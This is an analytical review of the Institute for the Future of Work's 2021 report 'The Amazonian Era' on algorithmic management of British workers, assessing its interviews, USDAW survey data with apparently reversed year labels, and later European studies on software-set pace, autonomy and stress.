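# The Amazonian Era: the Institute for the Future of Work's 2021 report on algorithmic management

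## What the report is and what evidence it rests on

*The Amazonian Era*, by Abigail Gilbert and Anna Thomas, is a report about software that manages people at work in Britain. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research charity, published it on 13 May 2021. Gilbert and Thomas warn that employers will keep people but treat them as machines, using software that breaks their work into countable units, sets a pace and intervenes when someone falls short of it. They see this as a nearer danger than job losses, the usual focus of debate about automation.

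Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline work, with or without a human manager confirming its decisions. For example, warehouse pickers, the staff who collect goods for an order, used to carry a clipboard and a paper list. Most now wear a device, according to *Understanding Technology and Automation* (2022) by the shopworkers' union USDAW. The device gives pickers instructions on what to fetch and lets the employer see where they are and how fast they are working.

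Gig platforms, which hand out short jobs through an app, had managed people by algorithm for years before 2021. In *The Amazonian Era*, Gilbert and Thomas argue that these methods had since spread to supermarkets, delivery, maintenance and food processing, where employers could buy them as ready-made software, and that the pandemic sped up their adoption.

IFOW judges the results against its Good Work Charter, a list of ten principles: access to work, fair pay, fair conditions, equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing, support, participation and learning. "Support" means having people or institutions, such as a union, to represent one's interests, and "participation" means having a say in one's working conditions. Much of the report's argument depends on the charter. Under it, a supermarket that installs scheduling software may have failed its staff on autonomy and dignity even if it dismisses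 nobody and employment figures show no harm. Someone who judges jobs only by pay and hours could accept every fact in the report and still find little to object to in the practices it describes.

### Authors, funders and versions

Gilbert was IFOW's principal researcher and Thomas its director. Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics and a co-chair of the institute, was among the other contributors. Funding came from Trust for London, a charitable foundation concerned with poverty in the city, and the Open Society Foundation, which George Soros founded.

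IFOW took up a subject that the Future of Work Commission (2017) had already examined. Tom Watson, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, convened the commission in September 2016 as a body independent of the party. Its report, which IFOW hosts on its website, treated good work as the test of whether new technology was serving people. IFOW campaigns as well as doing research. Thomas (2021), in *IFOW Newsletter May 2021*, urged the government to "act now", and IFOW is the research partner of the parliamentary group that opened an inquiry into workplace surveillance that same month. IFOW probably went looking for harm, which is a reason to look closely at how it gathered its evidence.

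The report exists in two versions. The first was subtitled "How algorithmic systems are eroding good work". A revision of 9 November 2021 changed the subtitle to "The gigification of work", gigification being the report's term for the spread of gig-economy management methods and contracts into conventional employment. Thomas's newsletter had already advertised a conference session under that name in May. The new subtitle shifts the emphasis from an effect to a process, which is easier to document. The change also makes the report awkward to cite, because the Institute for the Future of Work's main page for *The Amazonian Era* (2021) pairs the new subtitle with the original date of 13 May, while another page on the institute's site still has the old subtitle.

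The Amazonian Era explains in an endnote why it names the era after Amazon rather than Uber, the company more often used as shorthand for app-managed work. Amazon suits the report's thesis better. Uber's drivers are not ordinary employees, and a reader could think their situation is peculiar to taxis. Amazon exercises similar control in its own warehouses over many people on its payroll, whose position is much closer to a supermarket worker's.

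### Interviews, visits and a market review

Most of the research was qualitative. Gilbert and Thomas interviewed workers before the pandemic and again after it had started, and they ran focus groups. Interviews are good at showing how a system affects workers, including what they see on the screen, what happens when they miss a target, and whom they can complain to. One credible account is enough to establish that a practice exists, but interviews can't establish how common it is unless the researcher explains how participants were chosen. The report gives neither the number of interviews nor the sampling method, so readers can't tell whether ten people spoke or a hundred, or whether they came through a union, an employer or an advertisement. This also makes it harder to compare the interviews from before and after the pandemic started, because if different people spoke in each period, a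 change in tone may only reflect the change of speakers. The focus groups are also limited as evidence because people who talk about work together tend to converge on a shared account of it.

The authors also visited an Amazon fulfilment centre, a warehouse where staff pick and pack customers' orders. A visit lets researchers check descriptions against the building and equipment, but this one covered only a single site, run by the company whose practices the authors set out to find elsewhere.

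To show that gig-style management had spread, The Amazonian Era includes a desk review of 30 Connected Worker Platforms. These are adaptable systems, often phone apps, that instruct, schedule and record the work of people who do not sit at a desk. A desk review can establish what is for sale and how vendors describe it, but not whether a given employer has switched on a given feature. Vendors also have an incentive to overstate what their products do. The review is therefore much better evidence that gig-style management had become available to ordinary firms than that those firms were using it.

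Interviews with technology developers partly close that gap, because developers know what their customers ask for. Some said that employers were experimenting with data about their staff "just because they can". These developers had no obvious reason to embarrass their clients, but their evidence about employers' motives is second-hand. The three company case studies come closer to actual use, because researchers can follow one system through one firm and see how its parts fit together. However, three firms cannot represent a whole economy, and firms that let researchers in may differ from those that refuse.

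Together, these sources are reasonable evidence that the practices existed outside the gig economy by 2021 and that the tools for them were easy to buy. The report depends on its surveys for evidence of how many workers the practices affected and whether work had become worse.

### The union surveys

Members of the union USDAW answered two surveys, one in 2017 and one in 2020. They are in some ways a sensible group to ask. The union had over 420,000 members in 2019, according to its *Industrial Strategy for Retail* (2019), most of them in retail and others in warehousing, transport and food manufacturing. They are conventional employees in the sectors to which *The Amazonian Era* says gig methods had spread.

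They are also all union members, which could bias the answers in either direction. A recognised union may restrain an employer's harsher uses of software, so that members see less of them than other workers do. But people may also join a union because they are unhappy at work, and its campaigns may teach them to notice monitoring that others overlook.

How the respondents were recruited matters more. The web form for USDAW's *Technology and Automation at Work Survey* (2020), very probably the survey behind the report's 2020 figures, was an open call with a prize draw for a £100 gift voucher. Members with strong feelings about technology had more reason to fill it in than other members. Before the first question, members read that technology and automation were "fundamentally changing the way people work", that the pandemic had accelerated the change, and that the union would use the results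 in its campaign. A researcher who wanted neutral answers would have left those statements out. Roughly a thousand replies from a union of that size would be ample if USDAW had chosen the respondents at random, but getting more replies from volunteers would not remove the bias.

Trust for London's summary of the first version leads with three results, including that 49% of respondents found their work less fulfilling after changes over the previous five years. As the summary words it, the question covered changes in general, and software was only one of many that retail workers had been through. In the 2019 strategy paper, USDAW described a "constant cycle of restructures, store closures and contract variation" that had left staff overworked and underpaid, and it cited the British Retail Consortium's estimate that the industry had lost 74,000 jobs in 2018. The pandemic then brought further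 changes. A shopworker who felt less fulfilled in 2020 might have been thinking of a handheld device, colleagues who had left and not been replaced, or customers without masks.

The Amazonian Era has no comparison group, which would have helped to separate these causes. It could have compared workers under algorithmic management with similar workers without it, or followed the same shops before and after a system arrived. Its survey shows that many members were unhappy with how their jobs had changed and which of them blamed technology, but not how much of the unhappiness would have existed without the software.

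### The reversed year labels

Any claim that work is being eroded needs an earlier baseline, and the report's only numerical one is the 2017 survey. Several charts compare the two years, but their year labels are probably reversed.

The numbers of respondents are the best evidence for this. Some of the report's charts cover only the 2020 survey and are dated August to October 2020. Between 940 and 977 people answered the questions in them. In the charts that compare the years, the series labelled 2020 has about 1,455 respondents, and the series labelled 2017 has between 850 and 1,074. The 2020 survey is therefore about the same size as the series labelled 2017 and much smaller than the series labelled 2020.

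The commentary on one of the charts fits the same explanation. The Amazonian Era states that the share of workers who expected technology to worsen their performance, or to have no effect on it, rose by 20%. In the chart, the two answers add up to 50% (25 and 25) in the series labelled 2017 and 31% (17 and 14) in the series labelled 2020, a fall of 19 percentage points. If the labels are swapped, the share rises by 19 points, close to the 20 in the text.

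| | Series labelled 2017 | Series labelled 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 850 to 1,074 | about 1,455 |
| Expect technology to worsen performance or not affect it | 50% | 31% |
| Concerned about technology and job security | 46% | 41% |
| Likeliest true year | 2020 | 2017 |

One passage, on the quality of work, instead follows the year labels as printed. It uses figures from the other series, labelled 2020, in which 11% of workers expected technology to improve quality a lot, 31% expected no effect and 16% expected it to get worse. The two passages cannot both have the years right. If the labels are reversed, the passage on quality presents opinions from 2017 as current. It also describes the workers who expected no effect or worse quality as a majority, although they total 47%.

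A single mistake, swapping the labels, explains both the similar respondent numbers and the incorrect sentence about rising pessimism. The labels could be correct if USDAW kept collecting answers after October 2020 until it had about 1,455, and the charts with 940 to 977 respondents show an earlier subset of the same data. But then the 2017 survey would have to have drawn almost the same number of people as that subset by coincidence, and the sentence about rising pessimism would still be wrong.

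There is little outside evidence. The summaries that Trust for London and IFOW published in May 2021 contain no figures from 2017. USDAW's 2019 strategy paper mentions a joint survey with the Future of Work Commission, in which "over 40%" of members were concerned that technology would affect their job security. The paper appeared a year before the 2020 survey, so the figure must come from an earlier one, presumably that of 2017. "Over 40%" is a slightly more natural description of 41%, the figure in the series labelled 2020, than of 46%, but it fits both, so it is only weak evidence of a swap. The union's 2022 statement does not help, because it reports a third survey, of over 3,300 members at the end of 2021.

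A reversal is therefore the most likely explanation, but it isn't proven. If so, comparison-chart figures based on about 1,455 respondents come from 2017, and those based on 850 to 1,074 come from 2020. The first three results in Trust for London's summary don't compare the two surveys, so a reversal wouldn't affect them.

Even with the labels corrected, the rise in pessimism is weaker evidence than it looks. The samples were not random, and nothing shows that the two surveys reached the same kinds of members. If the 2020 survey drew more warehouse staff, or more members angry about the pandemic, it could show a large gap without anyone having changed their mind. Even with random samples of these sizes, chance alone could account for a difference of about four percentage points, which is far less than the 19-point rise on performance but only just under the five-point rise on job security.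 The combined figure also mixes people who expected technology to make their performance worse with people who expected it to make no difference. The first group grew from at most 17% to 25%, and the second accounted for roughly half of the total rise.

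## How software comes to direct the work

Software can record how fast people work without changing what they do. Gilbert and Thomas use a model they call the human data cycle to explain how software goes from recording work to directing it. Data represents the work, software sets standards from the data, and interventions push workers to meet the standards. The workers' response produces new data, which starts the cycle again.

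IFOW adapted the model from *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation. The Uber case* by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht (2022), which divides Karen Yeung's concept of "algorithmic regulation" into representation, direction and intervention. The article's issue is dated 2022, but it was out before IFOW's 2021 report, since the three researchers' own Weizenbaum Institute summarised it in *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020). In the article's main example, Uber's app sets drivers' rewards, aggregates customers' ratings and uses its interface to steer what drivers do. In return, drivers get some choice over when and where they work. A supermarket cashier depends on a supervisor for her shifts, so an employer that adopts similar software can also use shifts to enforce its targets.

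### What goes in, what comes out and where it breaks

Representation turns signals from tills, handsets, sensors and cameras, along with whatever workers enter themselves, into a record of countable events, such as a finished job or the number of items scanned in a minute. Work that produces no signal is missing from the record. *A smart place to work* (Evans and Kitchin, 2018) describes the consequences in a large Irish store, where a researcher spent nine weeks in autumn 2015 working in seven departments and interviewing 20 people. Staff ended up working "for the data", doing tasks to satisfy the system rather than to help customers. The store needed good service to compete, but its performance measures did not cover it.

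Naomi Climer, a co-chair of IFOW, made the same complaint in *The Amazonion Era*, an article on the human-resources news site The People Space about the report. She said that employers who introduced technology without much thought measured what was easy to measure, "like 95% work rate or where you physically are", and lost human contact and informal learning.

Standard setting turns records of past work into a target, such as the time allowed for a job. Someone has to decide whether the fastest past time, the average or something more generous should count as normal. That is a management decision, but it can look like a technical result once it is built into the software. Past data also reflects the conditions in which people worked. If a shop was short of staff while it collected the data, the software may treat that staffing level as sufficient.

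At the intervention stage, the system compares a worker's performance with the target, and the result may be a prompt on a screen, a talk with a manager or fewer shifts. Evans and Kitchin argue that the tool itself can carry out part of this intervention. Supervisors and security cameras used to keep up the pace at the checkout, but now the till records the pace with every scan, whether or not a supervisor is nearby. They also found that this kind of control was unreliable because systems were poorly connected to one another or failed, and managers then went back to ordinary supervision. Even a system that works perfectly will achieve little if it puts pressure on someone who cannot change the result.

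The report's cases of Sarah, Virginia and Adam, all pseudonyms, show different weak points in the cycle.

### Sarah's logged time

Sarah, an engineer, has to log 95% of her working time. The target is stricter than it sounds when converted into minutes. In the following illustration, only the 95% comes from her case.

A seven-hour shift has 420 minutes, so a 95% target leaves 21 minutes for everything that is not logged, which might include going to the toilet, helping a colleague and restarting a frozen app. If the software also takes the fastest recorded time for a type of job, say 28 minutes, as the standard, the remaining 399 minutes have room for 14 jobs. An engineer who needs 42 minutes for each job would take 588 minutes, nearly ten hours, to finish them. In seven hours she can finish at most 10 jobs with no unlogged time, or nine if she uses her 21 minutes.

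She could meet the logged-time target exactly and still fall five jobs short. The logged-time target penalises gaps between jobs and the standard time penalises slow work on each job, so together they leave her almost no slack. The reason the fastest job took 28 minutes also matters, because the engineer may have been unusually skilled, or the machine may have been new and the fault obvious. The standard can also tighten automatically. If one engineer, hurrying to keep up, finishes a job in 26 minutes, the list grows to 15 jobs.

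None of this requires sophisticated software. Most of the damage in this example comes from using the fastest time as the standard. Without replacing the system, a firm could use the median time instead, which would set a pace that half of all past jobs had met.

### Virginia's queue

Virginia works at a supermarket checkout. According to The People Space, heat sensors at the end of each till count the customers waiting, and other sensors record how fast she scans. Software turns the data into reports on queue length. If her queue is too long, her manager calls her in to discuss her performance, and she may get fewer shifts. Virginia says the queues are long because there are too few cashiers. Her manager answers that the system has chosen the right number. The only way she can speed up is to stop talking to customers while she scans.

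The heat sensors are an example of refractive surveillance, which means collecting data about customers and using it to judge or control workers. Levy and Barocas (2018) introduced the term in *Refractive Surveillance*, which describes several ways it can work in shops. Retailers can use counts of shoppers to forecast demand in blocks of 15 minutes instead of an hour, which makes it easier to give staff short shifts, or two shifts in a day with an unpaid gap between them. They can also rate individual workers by how customers behave around them. Systems that store customers' preferences make an experienced assistant easier to replace, and self-service can remove the need for an assistant.

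Levy and Barocas based this on what vendors were marketing to retailers and did not try to measure how common it was. Virginia's case suggests that a supermarket was at least rating its workers. Privacy rules written for shoppers would do little for her. A heat sensor can count a queue without identifying anyone in it, so a customer may have no reason to object, but Virginia could lose a shift because of the count.

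Queue length is a poor measure of one cashier's work. It depends on how many customers arrive, how much they buy, how many tills are open and how fast the cashier scans, and Virginia controls only her scanning speed. Her supervisor is responsible for the queues but has little more control over them, because software sets the staffing budget. A supervisor who cannot pay for another cashier can do little except make the current ones work faster.

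If the system has set staffing too low, the data may never show it. If Virginia speeds up, the queue shrinks and the staffing level looks correct. If she doesn't, the report shows a slow cashier. The manager could still be right, since forecasting software may well predict demand better than a supervisor can, and Levy and Barocas point out that employers lose sales when they schedule too few staff. But the system's own choice of staffing, which Virginia's manager cited, isn't evidence that the level is right. The shop could find out by opening one more till for a few weeks and comparing the queues.

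### Adam's camera

Adam is a delivery driver, and a camera films him while he works. A camera records far more than a till does, but someone has to review the footage, or software has to sort it into events, before the firm can use it to measure anything. Much of the context can be lost at that point. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child and one who brakes hard because he was looking at his phone could produce the same log entry. A firm can correct such an error if it keeps the footage and lets the driver comment on it, but not if the manager receives only the count of events.

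Cameras can also protect drivers, for instance when another motorist wrongly blames them for a crash. But drivers who know about the camera may change how they behave all day without ever receiving a warning, so this kind of intervention is hard to see in a firm's records. Climer said delivery drivers had told IFOW that they felt like a "human automaton".

### Harder work instead of fewer jobs

In all three cases a person still does the job. IFOW distinguishes six effects that automation can have on work, and replacing people is only one of them. It says the effect people usually overlook is work intensification, which means more tasks or more effort within the same working hours. One reason may be that employment statistics don't measure it. If Sarah's employer raises her list from ten jobs to 14, the firm still has one engineer on a seven-hour shift, and its output per hour has gone up.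 The software has made her more productive if it saved her effort, for example by planning a shorter route between jobs, but not if it only took away her pauses. An economist who saw only the staffing and output figures might conclude that it had made her more productive in either case.

### How employers obtain the software

Some firms build their systems in-house, and *The Amazonian Era* reports that the teams who build them never meet the workers affected. This makes it harder to notice where the systems represent the work poorly. A developer who has seen only the log of Sarah's jobs cannot know what she does in the minutes she leaves out of it.

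Other firms use a Connected Worker Platform, which they can fit to their own tasks without writing software. Gilbert and Thomas reviewed 30 such platforms and concluded that a company no longer needed engineers like Amazon's or Uber's to adopt gig-style management. In some cases a manager could download an app on a free trial.

The free trial matters because a large purchase usually goes through several people, any of whom might ask how the system affects staff. A manager may install an app to track cleaning without anyone else reviewing it, and may later find that it can also rank employees by speed.

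### Did the pandemic speed it up?

Gilbert and Thomas argue that the pandemic accelerated this. Managers had to oversee work from a distance, employers had to carry out and record hygiene checks, and fewer staff were on site. These are believable reasons to adopt a platform in 2020, but most were temporary. The effect would have lasted only if firms kept the software and found new uses for it, which an adaptable platform makes easy.

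The survey evidence for acceleration is thin. Of the USDAW members surveyed, 33% said technology had "extremely" changed their role. The respondents were volunteers, and the figure measures how much change they perceived, not whether the change was faster than before.

Another of the report's charts compares the technologies that members had seen at work with those that concerned them.

| Technology | Had seen it at work | Were concerned about it |
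|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | 2% | 16% |
| Electronic shift scheduling | 52% | 27% |

The number of members worried about facial recognition was eight times the number who had come across it, while for electronic scheduling it was about half. Familiarity may have reassured them, or many may have found an electronic rota convenient. They also may not have connected the rota on their phone with the staffing decisions behind it. Electronic scheduling was the more widespread of the two, and it was a fairly ordinary technology that could have been in place for years before the pandemic.

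A later study, *Sociotechnical Change in British Supermarkets* (Winton, Howcroft and Rubery, 2025), followed two British food retailers before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. One ran small convenience stores and the other ran larger shops outside town centres. The researchers carried out 36 interviews between October 2019 and February 2021, mainly with workers, managers and union officials connected to the two firms, and analysed over 400 newspaper articles from March 2020 to March 2023. They had planned the project before anyone knew of the virus, so unlike most research on the subject, it includes interviews recorded before the first lockdown, not just later recollections of that time.

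Before the pandemic, the researchers found managers preoccupied with cutting hours. The convenience chain had a team of thirty looking for tasks to eliminate, and one of its stores had lost half its staff hours in four years. The technology was basic. The chain bought a handset for stock checks and task allocation, which head office used to send decisions about the day's work straight to the shops. It also planned to have one "satellite manager" oversee several small stores. The other retailer introduced a system that generated rotas automatically, to prepare for removing its in-store human resources managers. Supervisors took over the rotas and a payroll budget without extra pay.

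When demand jumped in 2020, supermarkets relied mainly on people. They hired over 100,000 workers that year, and Tesco tripled its online capacity in six weeks. Between 2020 and 2022, nine of the ten biggest food retailers made agreements with outside platforms such as Deliveroo and Uber Eats. This could mean much more work for existing staff. One shop assistant had 15 to 20 minutes to collect the goods for an order, but two more could arrive in that time, leaving 15 minutes for all three.

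Much of this expansion did not last. Within a few months, Tesco shed most of the 12,000 order pickers it had hired early in the pandemic. Online food sales settled only three percentage points above their earlier level. Amazon had planned 3,000 checkout-free shops by 2021, but by 2023 it had 29 in the United States and 15 in London, and it later announced plans to abandon the technology. But self-service checkouts stayed, partly because customers had grown used to them.

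Winton and colleagues conclude that the pandemic did not permanently speed up technological change in food retail. Firms expanded what they already had, relied on cheap and flexible labour, and scaled back when demand fell. This conflicts with the claim of acceleration in *The Amazonian Era*, at least for supermarkets. Gilbert and Thomas also treat software as the main cause of changes to work, whereas Winton and colleagues see it as one tool in a long effort to cut costs, which also included simplifying jobs and removing layers of management. On their account, supermarkets would have given staff more to do even without new software.

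The two studies largely agree, however, on what happened to workers. Both describe central instructions sent to a device, software setting the rota, supervisors with responsibility but little power, and more work in each paid hour. The retailer with automatic rotas put its supervisors in much the same position as Virginia's. Winton and colleagues therefore support IFOW's description of the methods but weaken its account of when they spread. Retailers were already introducing the handsets and automatic rotas in 2019, and Evans and Kitchin had seen tills and handheld devices regulating shop work in 2015.

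The reversals are weaker evidence against IFOW than they first appear. They mostly concern online orders, delivery partnerships and temporary staff. Nothing in the study suggests that either retailer took back the handsets or returned to writing rotas by hand. The interviews ended in February 2021, and the account of later years relies on newspapers, which have far more reason to cover a shop without checkouts than a change in a scheduling program. Evidence from two retailers also doesn't show what happened in maintenance or parcel delivery, the kinds of work that Sarah and Adam do.

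In the wider economy, only 36% of British employers had invested in AI-enabled technologies over the previous five years, and just 10% of the rest planned to do so in the next two, according to a nationally representative survey by the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre (techUK, *Employers' Digital Practices at Work Survey*, 2023). The fieldwork ran from November 2021 to June 2022 (University of Sussex, *New report on AI at work*), so the survey should have picked up a general rush to automate during the pandemic. But its examples of such technologies were industrial robots, chatbots, smart assistants and cloud computing, so an employer whose managers had begun using a cheap scheduling app might well have answered no.

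## Intensified work and lost autonomy

Gilbert and Thomas visited an Amazon fulfilment centre, where they heard that a packer who met 100% of the required rate was working too fast to hold a conversation. Temporary packers had to reach 120%, and anyone at 80% or below got a serious warning.

If, for illustration, 100% meant 100 parcels an hour, a packer would have 36 seconds for each parcel and a temporary packer would have 30. Anyone who took 45 seconds would get a warning, so temporary packers would have to work 50% faster than the speed that triggers one. A packer who met the standard rate would get a warning for taking nine seconds longer on each parcel, which would leave little time to talk even without a rule against it.

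Temporary staff accept the higher rate partly because they hope for a permanent contract. If there are fewer permanent places than people who want them, a worker who reaches 120% may still lose out to a colleague who reaches 125%. Each worker gains by speeding up, whatever the others do, but if they all speed up equally, they work harder and their chances stay the same. Amazon gets extra effort from all of them but gives job security only to the few it keeps. Under the human data cycle, their speed may also raise the standard for the permanent staff they hope to join.

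In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson studied Amazon's fulfilment centres because researchers in their field still knew relatively little about how workers outside gig platforms experience algorithms.

Gilbert and Thomas found similar pressure at other employers. In one supermarket, an app tracked how fast staff restocked the shelves, and workers who were too slow faced disciplinary action. Some delivery drivers took risks to stay on schedule, which also endangered other road users. A firm that judges its schedule only by the delivery log, which records whether the van arrived on time, could count a reckless round as a success.

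### Control over hours, criteria and methods

The report uses three facets of autonomy from the organisational psychologist James Breaugh: control over scheduling, performance criteria and methods. Gilbert and Thomas claim that algorithmic systems "remove all three". Their figures come from USDAW's volunteer respondents, roughly 850 to 1,455 of whom answered a typical question.

On scheduling, 48% said that their employer set their hours with little or no input from them. Among those whose shifts are allocated by technology, 62% had had problems as a result. The second figure is closer to the claim because it concerns the software itself. It would be more informative alongside the same figure for workers whose managers write the rota by hand, since managers also forget childcare arrangements and change shifts at short notice. Breaugh's scheduling facet is also narrower than the survey question.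 It covers control over the order and timing of tasks, which a cashier can lack entirely even if she chooses all her own shifts.

Gilbert and Thomas report that 67% of respondents were not at all confident that they knew how their employer used data to judge them. This is a high figure for the most negative answer, but it measures what workers know rather than how much control they have. Amazon's packers know their required rate to the percentage point and still can't change it. Not knowing the criteria does a different kind of harm, because workers can't challenge a judgement without knowing its basis.

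The report describes how employers record work methods so that less skilled people can follow them. An experienced engineer might document a repair step by step, and a new recruit could then do it by following the steps on a phone. The recruit gets a job that would once have required years of training, but the engineer loses some bargaining power because the firm no longer depends on what only she knows. If she must follow the recorded steps herself, she also loses the freedom to do the job in a better way. This is deskilling in the usual sense, but the report bases its case on what the software makes possible and gives no figure for how many workers it has affected.

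The evidence supports the claim that employers can use such systems to reduce any of the three kinds of control, and that many USDAW members had little control over their hours or little idea of how their employer judged them. "Remove all three" is too strong, because 30% in the same survey did have input into their hours, and some of the developers and younger workers whom IFOW interviewed saw benefits in the technology. For example, an app that lets staff swap shifts without asking a supervisor could give them more control over their time, and a nervous new starter may be glad of exact instructions.

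### Gigification inside firms

A gig platform pays workers only when it has work for them. Gilbert and Thomas argue that conventional employers can get much of the same flexibility by guaranteeing only a few core hours and adjusting the rest as demand changes.

A shop assistant might have a contract for 16 hours a week but usually work 30. She needs 30 hours' pay to cover her rent and bills but is guaranteed only 16. Her manager can cut her income by nearly half without dismissing her or breaking the contract, so she has a strong reason to accept extra shifts at short notice and keep up with the software's requirements. The same contract might suit a student who wants extra hours only in the holidays.

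Union Syndicale's *Job Quality and Digitalisation*, a review of research, describes the resulting pressure as "incessant availability", meaning that workers have to stay free for scattered pieces of paid work, which cuts into their private time. The review treats algorithmic scheduling on gig platforms as the clearest example but finds similar practices common in traditional workplaces.

Deskilling makes this easier. Once a device stores the procedure, an agency worker can take over a task with little training, and the employer can treat the people who do it as interchangeable. The device also gives instructions and records results, so the firm needs fewer supervisors. That saves money but leaves fewer people who might notice that a worker is slow because of a broken trolley or a bad back.

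However, firms used agency staff and short contracts long before they had such software, and Winton and colleagues' study of two food retailers attributed the squeeze on hours to cost-cutting. Software probably makes these arrangements cheaper to run. An employer that was not trying to cut labour costs could use the same scheduling program to give people regular shifts.

### From expected harm to measured health

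In USDAW's survey, 55% of the volunteers who responded expected technology to worsen staff wellbeing. These are expectations, not measurements of anyone's health, and the year labels are probably reversed.

IFOW later collected better evidence by surveying British workers about both their health and the technologies they used, as part of the research behind *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025). A summary on the research blog beSpacific, *What impact does exposure to workplace technologies have on workers' quality of life?*, gives the sample as nearly 5,000. The technology news site TechSpot puts it at more than 6,000. The higher figure may include people whom the researchers left out of the analysis.

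The survey used EQ-5D-3L, a standard health questionnaire on which people report no problems, some problems or extreme problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. This is much better than asking people what they expect. But it is a coarse measure of the harm that *The Amazonian Era* describes, since a packer could come home exhausted every night and still report no problems in any of the five areas.

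*What impact does exposure to workplace technologies have on the quality of people's jobs?*, from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), reports that workers with more exposure to laptops, tablets and smartphones had a higher quality of life, while those with more exposure to wearables and remote sensors, AI software or robotics had a lower one. The economist Richard Layard, quoted in IFOW's *Does technology use impact UK workers' quality of life?*, said that the study "shows clearly how new technology can damage workers' wellbeing". That is a causal claim, but the differences could also come from the jobs themselves. People who use laptops at work tend to have better-paid office jobs, and people who wear trackers often do heavy or repetitive work that could harm their health without any tracker.

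The survey sorts workers by the devices they use, whereas IFOW's 2021 report is about what employers do with those devices. Most Connected Worker Platforms run on phones and tablets, so an app that times an engineer's every job would be counted among the technologies associated with better health. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why some tech has negative outcomes for employee wellbeing* notes the researchers' warning that one technology can improve flexibility and increase surveillance at the same time.

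*Is technology impacting workers' quality of life?* (2024), a survey report by the Institute for the Future of Work, found that workers had a better quality of life if they felt they had rights at work or if their employer's approach to personnel stressed wellbeing. So management style matters as well as equipment. This finding doesn't isolate the effect of software, because considerate employers may choose different systems, and it doesn't account for cost-cutting.

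### What managers report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed employers instead. It questioned over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, but not Britain, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, published by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. In the four European countries, an average of 79% of firms used at least some algorithmic management.

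The OECD's 79% figure covers many kinds of tool, with or without AI, including software that sets targets, rewards or sanctions performance, or keeps a leaderboard. A firm could count as a user if it had only one mild tool that affected few of its staff. The OECD also reports in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* that tools for evaluating workers were very common only in the United States. The tools closest to Amazon's warning system were therefore much less common in Europe than 79% might suggest.

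*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports that managers often thought the software improved their decisions and job satisfaction. They also complained of unclear accountability, tools whose logic they couldn't easily follow, and inadequate protection for workers' health. The last complaint carries some weight because it comes from people who use the tools and mostly like them. But managers' opinions don't measure workers' pace, autonomy or health, and they can't separate the effects of a tool from those of the firm that bought it.

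### The European workers' survey

The largest relevant study is AIM-WORK, a survey by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Interviewers telephoned randomly selected mobile numbers in late 2024 and early 2025 and reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. Random selection avoids the main weakness of USDAW's open web form, although Britain is again missing. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of employees who experienced each practice.

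| What software does automatically | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|
| Allocates working time, such as shifts | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points or prizes | 13% |
| Ranks workers | 12% |
| Gives instructions | 10% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |

Automatic scheduling was fairly common, but only one employee in twenty had their speed of work set by software, the practice at the centre of *The Amazonian Era*. The rate may be far higher among warehouse staff, but the Amazon packer's job is an extreme case in European work as a whole.

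Other results support Gilbert and Thomas. After controlling for country, industry, occupation and firm size, the JRC researchers found that algorithmic management was most common among people whose only digital tools at work were mobile devices. They take this as a sign that it is spreading beyond gig platforms through phones that coordinate physical work. IFOW made a similar argument from its review of Connected Worker Platforms. The JRC researchers also found slightly more algorithmic management where a union was present. If the same is true in Britain, USDAW's members may have seen more of these systems than other workers.

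The correlation between the number of algorithmic practices and a worker's autonomy was −0.05, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Squaring this figure shows that the practices account for about 0.25% of the variation in autonomy. The correlation with stress was 0.01. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues call such associations very weak, claim no causal effect, and warn that differences between sectors and occupations might weaken them further.

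An average over all workers can hide a small group with much worse jobs, but the researchers also sorted workers by the combination of practices they faced. About 7% were under "physical platformisation", in which software tracks their movements or location and also directs their work, a pattern typical of transport and industry. Another 2% were under "full platformisation", which combines every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management. Both groups had more stress and less autonomy than average. Fully platformised workers were about 0.3 standard deviations below the mean on autonomy, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the typical member of this group has less autonomy than roughly 62% of all workers.

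The two results are compatible. If 2% of workers have autonomy scores 0.3 standard deviations below everyone else's, the correlation between belonging to that group and autonomy is only about −0.04. So we would expect a weak correlation across the whole workforce if the harm affected only a few workers.

A further 9% were under "informational platformisation", mostly office workers whose employers monitor their computer activity and use software to evaluate their performance. They had around average or better conditions and relatively high wages, so monitoring and automatic evaluation evidently don't always produce bad jobs. This may be because office workers are harder to replace, or because their employers use the results more gently.

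The most awkward result for IFOW is that the 6% of surveyed workers who used no digital tools had as little autonomy as fully platformised workers, or less. They also had the lowest pay of any group. Clearly a job can deny people control without any software, and some of the jobs that software now directs may have offered little control to begin with. But workers without digital tools reported the least stress, and fully platformised workers the most. The survey is therefore better evidence that software is associated with pressure than that it took away autonomy workers once had.

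### Pace, pay and country

In a later JRC study of the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. The links with lost discretion and intensified work were strongest where software regulated how and how fast workers carried out tasks, and combining several practices tended to make the outcomes worse. These findings fit the 2021 report's emphasis on pace and suggest that an automatic rota alone is a much smaller concern than a rota combined with a timer and a ranking.

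Villani (2026), in *Work intensification, workers wellbeing and labour compensation*, examined machine-paced work using representative European data. People whose pace depended on a machine were more likely to work at high speed and to tight deadlines, and they had more stress. The stress came mainly from the faster pace rather than from the machines themselves, so employers who keep the software but slow the pace might avoid most of the harm. The machine that sets the pace can be an assembly line, so this evidence applies only indirectly to phone apps and handheld scanners.

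Villani also tested a common defence of hard jobs, that employers have to pay more to fill them. He found no significant wage premium for intensified work among most workers. Amazon's temporary packers at least had the prospect of a permanent job, but most people who work at high speed seem to get little in return.

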